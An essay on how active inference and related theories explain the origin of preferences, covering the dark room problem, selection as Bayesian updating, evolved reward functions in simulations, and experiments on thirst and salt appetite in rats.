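Klein (2018) argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that the problem is still serious for predictive processing, a family of theories, closely related to active inference, in which the brain works by reducing its prediction errors. The problem persists because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. In a passage quoted by Sun and Firestone (2020) in *The Dark Room Problem*, Klein imagines lying there with his eyes shut and correctly predicting that he will get hungrier and then die, but the accuracy of that prediction gives him no reason to get up.

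Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that some predictions, which they call optimistic, do not follow the evidence. The body keeps expecting enough glucose throughout a famine because this expectation has a high innate precision. Hunger is then a prediction error that food can remove but better forecasting cannot. The mechanism resembles the fixed set points of Stephan and colleagues, which sensory input could not revise.

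*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) explains another of Klein's objections using the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If evidence could revise this prediction, a long thirst would count against it. Yet people who learn that the water is contaminated should revise it at once. Adding exceptions for dirty water, fasts and hunger strikes would make the prediction endlessly long, and people aren't born knowing some of these exceptions, such as the rules of a religious fast.

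Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that precision varies with the situation. In their view, a hunger striker has temporarily given an ideological expectation more precision than the expectations about the body. That may be right, but precision then determines what the person wants, so the theory has to explain how each expectation gets its precision. They mention innate settings, repetition, and learning from parents and peers in their short reply.

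Pessimistic predictions are also a problem for the idea that predictions fulfil themselves. Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* describes someone who predicts drinking too much on a night out and asks friends to keep watch. If predictions drove action, this prediction would make the person drink more.

Junker and colleagues point out that these objections apply to an older version of the theory, which has no separate C. With a separate C, the person can forecast heavy drinking while C gives it a low probability, and can learn that the water is contaminated while C still gives a high probability to being healthy and not thirsty. In their own example, an agent that prefers to see red still prefers it after learning that its world is entirely blue. An animal could therefore inherit a preference for something it has never met. But C now works like a desire, so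 the theory can no longer explain action with beliefs alone.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, trace the paradox to the assumption that agents need accurate models of the world. In their earlier simulation, *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017), a light-seeking agent behaved adaptively even though its model barely resembled its surroundings. Likewise, a bacterium that always expected more sugar than it found could do well by constantly moving towards it. Such an agent has no reason to sit in the dark, because its survival doesn't depend on accurate predictions.

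This answer to the dark room weakens the claim that inherited expectations record the typical states of ancestors, since selection would keep whichever expectations led to the best behaviour, whether or not they were true. Friston, by contrast, holds that a successful agent becomes an approximately optimal model of its environment. Van de Cruys and colleagues take a middle position, that expectations should be optimistic but "sufficiently realistic", because an agent that expects too much is soon disappointed and loses confidence in its later expectations.

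### Does the argument go in a circle?

*Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* explains exploration by proposing that agents "expect to explore and would be surprised if they did not". Sun and Firestone object that this kind of explanation would fit any behaviour. By the same reasoning, people dance because they predict they will not stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

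Sun and Firestone compare explaining behaviour by predictions about oneself with the behaviourism of B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Skinner held that people who talk to themselves when nobody is around are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or so loosely true that it explained nothing. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to explanations based on self-prediction.

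Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, respond that expected free energy gives an agent a specific reason to leave the room, which is to learn something that will reduce its surprise later. Such models make testable predictions, for example about eye movements. But curiosity cannot replace preferences, because the FrozenLake agent with a flat C had no reason to choose the Frisbee over the hole. Sun and Firestone add that Seth and colleagues do not say how far ahead an agent looks, and that a terminally ill patient may still take a long-awaited trip with little time left to use anything learned from it.

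Sun and Firestone also imagine the dark room with a thermostat and a drip that supplies everything the body needs. Most people would still leave. A defender could add inherited expectations about friends and walks, but Sun and Firestone reply that this would just be a list of desires. An ascetic's optimistic prediction would be a day of solitary meditation, which shows that people are not bound by their evolutionary drives. This is a good argument against the claim that all preferences are inherited, but some still could be, since an ascetic who fasts still gets hungry.

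Explaining behavior by preferences is most circular when researchers use "preferred" and "typical" as synonyms. Harrison and colleagues, for instance, equate phenotypic states with "preferred, characteristic, or unsurprising" ones. Someone might ask why a badger returns to its sett at dawn. If "it prefers the sett" means only that badgers are usually in their setts at dawn, the answer restates the behavior it was meant to explain.

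Friston partly accepts the charge of tautology. He writes that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist", calls the tautology deliberate and compares it to natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. When Clark asks whether the whole hypothesis is a tautology, Friston answers "Yes and no". He grants that it is a truism that agents which frequent unsurprising states are often in those states. But he argues that the theory's content lies in explaining how they do this, for example by claiming that they must infer the causes of their sensations.

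A tautology can be useful. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* cites Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities, and asks whether Friston's principle is similarly helpful or just mathematics with no use. Biologists avoid circularity in "survival of the fittest" by identifying the useful trait separately. They can measure the thickness of snails' shells, predict which snails crabs will eat, and only then count the survivors. To do the same for preferences, researchers would have to identify what an animal expects without using the behaviour that the expectation is supposed to explain.

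Thornton shows that without such a check, "reduce surprise" can fit several different actions and so predict none of them. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that are all built to reduce surprise and differ only in how they assign probabilities. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of the picture. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. A third expects texture and wanders off until it is looking at a tartan flag. The last recognises a pink elephant and flees.

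Clark answers that selection would eliminate most such robots, and Friston answers that only one model has the lowest free energy in a given environment. Clark then notes that many species live in the same wood, and he doubts that any one of them is optimal. Friston suggests ranking species by their average surprise. That ranking seems doubtful because it might favour a tick, which can wait on a grass stem for months, over a fox, though both are successful animals.

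### A distribution in the notebook or in the brain

Much of this dispute comes from two ways of reading the probability distribution over an organism's typical states. On the first reading, the distribution is a description that a biologist could compile by following a thousand badgers, whether or not badgers had brains. On the second, something in the badger encodes the distribution and uses it to select actions. *Active inference goes to school* moves from the first reading to the second within a few lines. It first describes the states that are most probable given an organism's phenotype, and then a generative model that the brain encodes and uses to bring those states about.

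The circularity objection succeeds against the description. If badgers began to sleep in trees, the notebook would change to match, so it cannot explain why they sleep in setts. An encoded preference can explain that, but whether one exists is an empirical question. The person in the previous section whose weight settled at 70 kilograms had a typical weight without any stored target. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) makes a related distinction between an agent's physical dynamics, which anyone can observe, and the beliefs that a researcher assigns to its brain states.

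Friston and colleagues use "model" to mean the whole organism, including its body, so the wavelengths to which the eye responds count as prior assumptions about light. Every organism inherits expectations in this sense, but that does not mean it has a C against which it compares plans.

Newly hatched sea turtles show how much the two distributions can differ. Those that survive spend nearly all of their lives in the sea, so a description of the species would give the sea a very high probability. On the beach at night, however, hatchlings crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. For most of the species' history that was the water, but where hotels light up the shore, many crawl inland and die. They inherited a tendency to approach brightness, which researchers could discover only by observing turtles where brightness and the sea lay in different directions.

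### Rare events that matter

Even if a brain encodes its ancestors' typical states, how often a state occurred is a poor guide to how much it matters. *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) gives the example of the male funnel-web spider, who lives almost entirely in a den, where he ambushes passing prey. No female will come to him, so he has to go out to mate, where conditions are dangerous and unpredictable. Each further day in the den reduces surprise, but a male who never leaves it has no descendants.

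Suppose male spiders spend one hour in a thousand away from the den to mate, and C copies this frequency. Mating then has a surprise of 6.9 nats and staying home 0.001. A male that minimised surprise would never go out. One that minimised risk would try to match the frequencies in C, but his penalty for never going out would be only 0.001 nats per hour. In the earlier example, the penalty for being half a degree too warm was 0.5 nats, 500 times as much, so almost any danger outside would outweigh the preference for mating.

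A review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers Godfrey-Smith's earlier version of the objection by repeating that surprise is relative to a model and that models differ between species. This works for a human in a dark room but not for the spider, whose typical place is a dark den. The neuroscientist Anil Seth's reply to the dark room problem is that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith answers that reproduction keeps nothing the same for the spider, which is perfectly well regulated in its den. Klein similarly argues in a note that existing differs from being well adapted, because evolution also requires organisms to reproduce.

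### Counting lives instead of hours

A better reply is that preferences apply to whole lives. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's textbook describes a preference for a course of action as a belief about the "future trajectories of states" that an agent will visit. Mating takes up few of a male spider's hours, but all his male ancestors mated. In a distribution over his ancestors' lives, a life without mating therefore has zero probability and infinite surprise.

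The reply depends on which lives are counted. A female cod lays millions of eggs and nearly all of the young die early, so in a distribution over all cod, the typical cod would be eaten young by another fish. Counting only ancestors excludes the cod that died before breeding, but it brings in reproductive success through the choice of sample. It also isn't enough to explain preferences, because a spider's ancestors all mated but may also all have carried mites, which spiders do not seek out.

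We can distinguish mating from mites by comparing ancestors with all the males that hatched. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last column is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups.

| Event in a male's life | Share of ancestors | Share of all males | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mating | 100% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Carrying mites | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Being eaten before maturity | 0% | 70% | −∞ |

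The ratio is crude, because living in a den would score zero if every male had one, even though a male without a den might soon die. But unlike frequency alone, the ratio gives mating a high value and being eaten a low one, because it measures something close to Darwinian fitness.

Preferences could also depend on context, as Deane allows. A mature male in the breeding season could then have a C that favours walking in the open. If such males do spend most of their time walking, their most frequent behaviour is again the important one. But a theorist can always find some context in which an animal's behaviour is typical, which could make the explanation circular again. Experiments could prevent this. If a hormone or day length switches the preference on, researchers can change that signal and see whether males leave their dens early.

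Godfrey-Smith's other example is harder to explain with any preference over observations. Many corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, in response to cues in the environment. Fertilisation can occur if other corals of the same species do so at the same time. The coral never finds out whether its timing was good, and better timing does not make its later sensations any smoother. One might say that the population registers the result, as genes for good timing become more common. Godfrey-Smith replies that "prediction" is then a metaphor and places no constraint on what an individual does. A coral could still inherit a tendency to release its eggs when the right cues arrive. That tendency would concern only the cues and the release, even though it spread because it led to fertilisation.

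## How could natural selection install a preference?

Suppose half the trout in a lake inherit a preference for cold water and half inherit a preference for slightly warmer water. If the trout that seek cold water leave more offspring, their preference will become more common. This example leaves open whether the preference is also an accurate expectation and how genes could produce it. Mathematical work on natural selection addresses the first question, and simulations and an argument about the genome address the second.

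### Selection and Bayes' rule

Let the fitness of each type, f, be the average number of surviving offspring per fish, and let it be 1.2 for the cold-water type and 1.0 for the other. A type's share of the next generation, x′, is its present share, x, times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of the population:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ fᵢ / f̄

The average fitness is 1.1, so the share of the cold-water type rises to 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1 = 0.545, and the share of the other type falls to 0.455. Biologists call this formula the replicator equation.

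Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, pointed out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(Hᵢ|E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E|Hᵢ) / P(E)

| Replicator equation | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Share of a type now | Probability of a hypothesis before the evidence |
| Fitness of the type | Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true |
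| Average fitness | Overall probability of the evidence |
| Share in the next generation | Probability of the hypothesis after the evidence |

Someone picks at random between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time, tosses it and gets heads. The probability that the coin is biased is now 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55, which is again 0.545. The answers agree because only the ratio matters, and 0.6 to 0.5 is the same ratio as 1.2 to 1.0. Each further head, or each further generation of trout, adds ln 1.2 (0.18 nats) to the log odds. After ten generations, 86% of the trout prefer cold water.

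Equivalences of this kind are weak evidence that natural selection really is Bayesian inference, although Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, draws that conclusion from them and argues that inference is therefore not confined to minds. Two savings accounts that start with £100 each, one paying 20% interest and the other none, will hold 0.545 and 0.455 of the total after a year. These shares follow the same formula, but nobody would say that the money had inferred anything. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, cites a similar caution from Cosma Shalizi, who discovered the match independently of Harper. Shalizi's point was that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, not the reverse. Harper also treats Bayesian inference as the special case, because a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are.

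The main difficulty for active inference is that fitness doesn't measure how well an animal predicts its sensations. In Bayes' rule, P(E|H), which corresponds to fitness, is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence, much as an animal's model gives a probability to its sensations. But fitness is a number of offspring, and nothing in the replicator equation connects it to prediction. The male funnel-web spider that never leaves his den, for example, encounters little surprise but has a fitness of zero. The match between the two equations therefore lets us say that a population "learns" which preferences lead to offspring, but it gives no reason to think that those preferences are good predictions.

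The match also leaves out mutation. A type with a share of zero stays at zero whatever its fitness would have been, so selection alone cannot introduce a preference that no trout already has. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) adds mutation between existing types and shows that the result corresponds to prediction in a hidden Markov model, where the true state can change between observations. If 1% of each type's offspring mutate into the other type, the cold-water share rises to 0.5445 instead of 0.5455. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the coins had been swapped after the toss would be less confident by the same amount.

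Iacovacci adds that the match assumes an infinite population. In a real lake, a useful preference could disappear because the few trout that had it happened to die young. He proposes instead treating each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control. If a mutation raises an offspring's temperature set point by a tenth of a degree, the difference in fitness between offspring and parent measures the effect of that change. His proof covers only asexual organisms with one copy of each gene, in an unchanging environment. But his approach suits preferences rather well, because a set point can affect fitness without being a forecast.

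### Priors tuned over generations

Friston, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics*, try to supply the missing connection between fitness and surprise. They propose that an organism's genotype encodes the generative model it begins life with. Besides DNA, their "extended" genotype includes factors such as the conditions an embryo needs to develop. Over many generations, selection changes the model's parameters, much as learning changes them within a single life. In their view, a bacterium from a hot spring does badly in a cool pond because its genotype encodes a model that predicts hot surroundings.

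They score a life by the surprise of the whole path that the organism takes through its possible states, which physicists would call the path's action:

A = −ln p(path | genotype)

Friston and colleagues then assume that, once evolution reaches a steady state, the probability of finding a genotype is proportional to the probability of its path. A genotype whose path is 0.18 nats less surprising than another's would be 1.2 times as common. They derive from this that genotypes change by a noisy descent towards lower action, so low action corresponds to high fitness.

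Friston and colleagues apply the idea to bacteria that meet a new antibiotic. The bacteria's model gives a high probability to an intact cell wall and a low probability to antibiotic inside the cell, so the drug causes a large departure from the expected path. Over generations, gene frequencies change until the bacteria expect higher levels of an enzyme that breaks the drug down. Biologists would normally say instead that resistant bacteria survived. They accept that this is a reframing, but argue that it is useful because it lets researchers state exactly which outcomes an organism expects and derive predictions from those expectations.

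The argument depends on the assumption that common genotypes are the ones with probable paths. Friston and colleagues call this plausible but say they did not examine when it holds. They also outline a simulation of the theory but did not run it. A researcher would generate creatures from a set of genotypes, let each live by active inference, add up its free energy over its lifetime, and adjust the genotypes to reduce the total.

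Taken literally, this procedure would bring back the dark-room problem, because a genotype could score well by producing a creature that expects very little and receives very little. Friston and colleagues say that the score should favour paths that lead to opportunities to reproduce, which would make the dark room score badly. But this condition brings in fitness from outside the theory. The theory then describes how selected preferences might be written down, while the number of offspring still determines which ones are selected.

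### Simulated evolution of values

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world of agents that inherited what they valued and learned how to get it. Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network rated the agent's situation with a single number, using weights that came from the agent's genes and never changed during its life. The action network chose where to move. It also started with inherited weights, but the agent adjusted them during its life, making moves that raised the rating more likely in similar situations and moves that lowered it less likely. An agent that inherited a high rating for nearby plants would learn to approach them, and eating them would improve its chance of reproducing.

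Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* because the original paper left out many settings and reported no statistical tests. Their world is a 100-by-100 grid with plants to eat, carnivores, walls, and trees in which agents can hide. They ran 4,000 trials of each version. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

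| Version | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, and it added only about 60 steps when combined with learning. Those 60 steps don't isolate the effect of inherited values, because evolution also set the action network's starting weights. The trials were also short, whereas Ackley and Littman had reported some of their most interesting results after more than three million steps, which would give selection far longer to work.

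One of those results was the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that agents at first had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually became innate. Another was "shielding", in which good innate behaviour protected a bad learning system from selection. For example, if agents are born fleeing carnivores, an evaluation network that rates carnivores highly may do little harm, and selection will not remove it. An inherited preference could decay this way while the behaviour it once produced stayed the same, so an animal that reliably avoids predators may not have inherited a dislike of them.

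Ackley and Littman's agents raise the question of what an inherited evaluation should contain. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, note that reinforcement learning leaves the source of reward unspecified, which is the same gap that active inference has with C. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, fill it by separating reward from fitness. Fitness, F, is a score for an agent's whole life history, h, and the agent does not learn from it. Reward, r, is the signal that it does learn from. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness across the environments in which such agents might live:

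r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

To find the reward function that selection would favour, a researcher tries out many, lets an agent learn with each one for a lifetime, and compares the resulting fitness. The best reward function can differ from fitness itself. For example, a bird might live for 100 days in a place where seed pods are empty for the first 50 days and full for the rest, and need 20 days of practice to learn to open them. If it enjoys only eating, it has no reason to practise until the pods fill, so it eats for 30 days. If it also enjoys opening pods, it practises on the empty ones, is ready on day 50, and eats for 50 days. Selection would therefore favour a liking for opening even empty pods, although fitness depends only on seeds.

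In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the best reward functions produced both extrinsic motivation, which comes from the results of behaviour, and intrinsic motivation, which comes from the behaviour itself. They conclude that there is no sharp boundary between the two, and that rewarded behaviours differ in how directly they lead to reproductive success. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue that the best reward can differ from the designer's own goal because well-chosen internal rewards can make up for an agent's limitations. The bird in the example needs a liking for pods because it cannot foresee that they will fill. So the best values for an animal to inherit depend on how well it learns and plans, as well as on where it lives.

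Singh and colleagues also review evidence that animals inherit a liking for exploration. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. If an animal learns to like something because it leads to food, the liking normally fades once food stops following, but the liking for exploration does not. Children also begin to explore very soon after birth. These findings are good evidence for an inherited drive, but not necessarily for an inherited entry in C, because expected free energy already favours plans that bring information.

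### A preference with no stored value

The evaluation network and the reward function are both separate components that hold an agent's values. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) tried to evolve a preference without such a component. A network of ten neurons controlled a simulated two-wheeled robot that could approach either of two kinds of light, A and B. The connections to each neuron changed only when that neuron's firing rate left certain ranges.

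Each internal neuron had two of these stable ranges, from 0.15 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. Iizuka and Di Paolo assigned one range to light A and the other to light B. They call the set of ranges for one light a "homeostatic box". They then evolved a population of 60 robots. A robot's fitness depended on approaching the target light while its neurons stayed in that light's box. When both lights were present, the non-target light blinked.

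After evolution, the researchers showed one successful robot 100 pairs of lights in which neither light blinked. The robot always approached one of the two and changed its choice only four times. When they stopped its connections from changing, it kept approaching the light it had been choosing. In another test, they removed light A while the robot was on its way there. The robot usually did not go to light B, the only one left, even though evolution had favoured robots that approached single lights.

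The surroundings also affected how long a preference lasted. The robot changed its preference 1.16 times per 100 pairs on average when the lights appeared in varying positions, and only 0.25 times when they always appeared in the same places relative to its body. Iizuka and Di Paolo conclude that the preference came from the way the robot's network and behaviour kept each other stable, and was not located in any part of the robot. If animals have preferences like this, a neuroscientist looking for a stored C would not find one, just as nobody could find a stored target for a body weight that settles at 70 kilograms.

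This detailed study of a single robot shows that such a preference is possible, but not that it is common. The term "evolved preference" also overstates evolution's role, because Iizuka and Di Paolo placed the boxes themselves, largely arbitrarily, and evolution only linked each box to a behaviour. They accept that this severely limits the robot's autonomy, and suggest that a later version should form its stable ranges through its own activity.

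### What genes can point to

The simulations also made inheritance easier than it is for animals. Every agent in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's world had the same 28 inputs, one of which always indicated how close the nearest plant to the north was. A gene could attach a value to that input because it meant the same thing in every agent and generation. Discrete models of active inference have a similar convenience, since the modeller lists all possible outcomes before filling in C.

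Genes can direct the growth of an animal's receptor for sugar, or a neuron that responds to heat, and connect it to a circuit with a reference value. The receptor and the circuit develop in much the same place in each member of the species. But no receptor responds to money, marriage or death. A person has to learn these concepts, and the neurons that come to represent them probably differ from one brain to another.

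Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues from this that many human values are inaccessible to the genome. To make people afraid of death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death and then produces fear. They would need to specify where to connect the circuit, but the concept of death has no predictable location in the brain. Turner compares this to finding the concept of a tree inside a trained artificial neural network, which is hard even for researchers who can inspect the whole network, and genes cannot inspect a brain at all. He infers that such values must arise indirectly, from simpler inherited signals combined with learning.

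The argument is that C cannot arrive with entries already filled in for things the animal has yet to learn about. A gull, for example, could not inherit a preference for fishing boats in this form, however useful boats were to its parents. A larger genome would not help, because the problem is location. The argument still allows that genes influence values.

One reply from active inference is that organisms were regulating their growth, finding food and avoiding danger long before any of them had a complex brain. The circuits for these goals therefore already existed, and selection never had to find the goals inside a learned model of the world. When more complex brains evolved, selection could connect them to the older circuits through interoception. Genes could then fix the expectation of not being hungry and leave the animal to learn which objects end hunger. The older circuits would mostly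 define what hunger is.

This reply is compatible with much of Turner's argument, including the claim that genes do not specify a preference for bread. The disagreement is over how much a bodily signal can convey. A state such as fear or sexual arousal summarises a good deal about an animal's situation, so an expectation about that state can guide complicated behaviour. It is also possible that distant ancestors had much simpler models of the world, in which something like "food" did have a fixed location, and that later species inherited circuits built around it.

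Bodily signals explain some values better than others. Hunger has an obvious bodily variable, but it is less clear which variable would make a person love their own children in particular. Genes could not describe a particular individual, but they might specify a rule that picks out the right one from experience. For example, goslings follow a conspicuous moving thing that they see soon after hatching. This is nearly always their mother, although some goslings followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz instead.

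Beavers appear to depend on a similarly simple cue. They have piled sticks near a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, where there was no stream to dam. They apparently inherited a response to the sound, and in the wild that response produces a pond. Mistakes like these suggest that animals inherit preferences for simple cues, because an animal that had inherited a preference for its mother or for a pond would not be satisfied by a zoologist or a loudspeaker. For the fear of death, the available cues include pain and breathlessness. A healthy person who buys life insurance feels neither, so any inherited preference behind that purchase must have led to it through a great deal of learning.

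## How does a bodily need become a wish for a particular thing?

A newborn baby that is short of water cannot want a glass of water, because it does not yet know what a glass is. Pezzulo and colleagues propose that evolution supplies a first set of priors about the body, such as a good level of glucose in the blood, and that these constrain the priors the animal learns later, which become its goals. On this account, an adult who crosses town for a particular lemonade would want it because similar drinks have brought the body back towards a state that the person was born expecting.

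### From a reflex to a plan

Thirst starts with a reflex. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys hold back water. An animal inherits both the target concentration and this response. But the kidneys can only save water that the body already has, so eventually the animal must drink.

The benefit of drinking is hard to learn because water takes several minutes to dilute the blood, and by then the animal may have done many other things. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that the brain learns a model that links events outside the body to later changes inside it. The feeling of water in the mouth can then stand in for diluted blood. The animal acts to produce that feeling, which it can do at once, and its blood recovers later.

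Animals also learn which events come before a drink. A dog that hears the tap before its bowl is filled may begin to lick its lips at the sound. The licking is inherited, but the dog has to learn what the tap means. Learned cues can also trigger corrections inside the body. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an experiment in which rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to begin an inherited warming response at the cue.

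With enough repetition, an action can become a habit that is no longer controlled by the inherited need that helped to create it. Someone who drinks from a bottle at every red light may do so even when they are not thirsty. Psychologists test for habits by making a reward worthless, for example by feeding rats until they are full. Rats with a little training in pressing a lever for food then stop pressing, but rats with a lot of training carry on. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that long practice gives the brain's low-level predictions about the movement so much precision that higher levels, which track hunger, can no longer override them.

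A hiker who fills two bottles the night before a walk isn't thirsty yet. The hiker has had to learn nearly everything this plan involves, including what a bottle is and that the route has no streams. Only the expectation of a well-hydrated body is inherited. Because of that expectation, an afternoon without water scores badly when the hiker compares possible futures.

Pezzulo and colleagues treat reflexes, conditioned responses, habits and plans as levels of one hierarchy, in which higher levels set targets for lower ones. Many psychologists think that habits and plans come from separate systems that compete for control. The lever experiments cannot show which view is right, because both predict that the heavily trained rats will keep pressing.

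### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin give a more exact account of how a need makes a particular outcome valuable. They start from reinforcement learning and derive its reward from the body's set points. Let h be the current level of a bodily variable and h* its set point. The animal's drive, D, is its distance from all of its set points together:

D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

H stands for the whole list of levels, and n and m determine how steeply drive grows with distance. An outcome that changes the levels by K has a reward equal to the fall in drive:

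r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single variable is the square of its deficit. The table gives the reward for a drink that adds one unit of water.

| Water below set point | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 units | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same drink is very rewarding to a thirsty animal and slightly unpleasant to one that has had enough. The reward also depends on other needs. If the animal in the first row is also three units short of food, the reward for the drink falls from 5 to about 2.9. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

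Drive is related to a preference distribution. Keramati and Gutkin propose that a species has a distribution over bodily states in which p(H) is proportional to e^(−D), so drive equals surprise apart from a constant. A reward of 5 then means that the state after the drink is e⁵ (about 150) times as probable as the state before it. This distribution is the same in every row of the table, so the drink's value changes only because the animal's distance from the preferred state changes.

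A reward and a preference distribution still measure different things. The distribution rates the state the animal is in, while the reward rates a change of state. An animal that stays at its set points all day has the lowest possible surprise but earns no reward at all. This might seem to encourage an animal to make itself thirsty for the pleasure of drinking. Suppose one animal goes from a deficit of three units to two and then to zero, earning rewards of 5 and 4. Another first lets its deficit grow to four units and then drinks until it reaches zero, earning −7 and 16. Both earn 9 in total. But if a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, the first animal earns 8.6 and the second only 7.4. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result, in which γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps per step and D₀ is the starting drive:

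total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

As long as the discount factor γ is below one, the behavior that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points. The theory therefore gives a reason why animals should prefer earlier rewards.

Reward also has to arrive before the body has absorbed anything, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates K from taste and other sensations in the mouth. They support this with an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water instead. Animals that received this water in the mouth soon switched to the yellow key, but those that received it through a tube into the stomach showed no interest in the new key. Yet when animals received water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, however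 it was divided. So what they wanted depended on the sensation of drinking, even though they stopped when their bodies had enough water. An estimate based on taste can also be wrong, which may be why animals like saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

### A lever that predicts disgusting salt

If value depends on the current need, a change in the body should be able to make an animal want something it has only ever disliked. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested this with 12 rats and a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. Rats normally refuse to drink anything that salty, so the researchers delivered it into the mouth through a small tube. Just before each dose of salt, a lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A second lever and a different sound came before each dose of sugar water, and a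 third lever was followed by nothing.

Over at least 50 of these pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected them with two drugs that mimic a severe sodium shortage, which laboratory rats almost never experience because their food contains plenty of sodium. The next day, the salt lever came out again, but no salt followed.

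The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the sodium shortage had not simply made them more active. Later that day the researchers gave them the salt again. The rats now responded to it with the tongue movements and paw licking they normally made for sugar, about 40 times as often as on any earlier day. Five days after the test, when their sodium had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

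Every dose of this salt had been unpleasant, so a value stored with the lever would have been negative and would have kept the rats away. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats had stored the link between the lever and a salty taste, and that when the lever reappeared, their brains worked out what the taste was worth. The drive formula shows how this could happen. If a dose adds two units of sodium, it raises the drive of a rat at its set point from 0 to 4, a reward of −4. The same dose lowers the drive of a rat that is four units short from 16 to 4, a reward of 12.

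This result counts against the simplest version of Keramati and Gutkin's model, which learns the value of each action by trying it in each bodily state. A rat in a new state would not yet have learned what any action is worth in that state. Another version of their theory predicts an action's outcome and then calculates how far that outcome would reduce the drive, so it could value the salt immediately.

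Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), which adds the logarithm of a factor, κ, to the learned value of a cue. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the learned value stays the same. If the learned value is −2 and a sodium shortage raises κ to 20, the new value is −2 + ln 20, or about +1. But the sugar lever became no more attractive, so κ would have to apply only to salt, and the formula doesn't explain how the brain restricts it in this way.

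An active inference model could give the rats a fixed preference for a normal sodium level and a belief that salty things restore it, or a preference about the taste itself that switches when sodium runs low. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. Either way, the rats must have inherited some connection between a shortage of sodium and the taste of salt, because they had never had a chance to learn it. They did learn to associate salt with that particular lever. This is unusually clear evidence for the kind of anchoring that Pezzulo and colleagues describe.

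Yet rats do not always adjust so quickly. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats newly short of sodium did not perform actions that would have earned them salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. In other experiments, though, a shortage immediately made rats press a lever that had its own association with salt. Robinson and Berridge think the crucial difference is a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on this research, gives an everyday example of an unrecognised need. After missing a meal, the author's children get grumpy instead of hungry, and are shocked by how much they want the food once they take a bite.

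These failures are a problem for the idea that an animal plans with an inherited preference over bodily states. A rat that preferred normal sodium levels and knew that salt would restore them should have worked for salt straight away. Perhaps the rats' planning system had not yet learned what salt does for a body short of sodium, even though some other part of the brain already responded to the cue.

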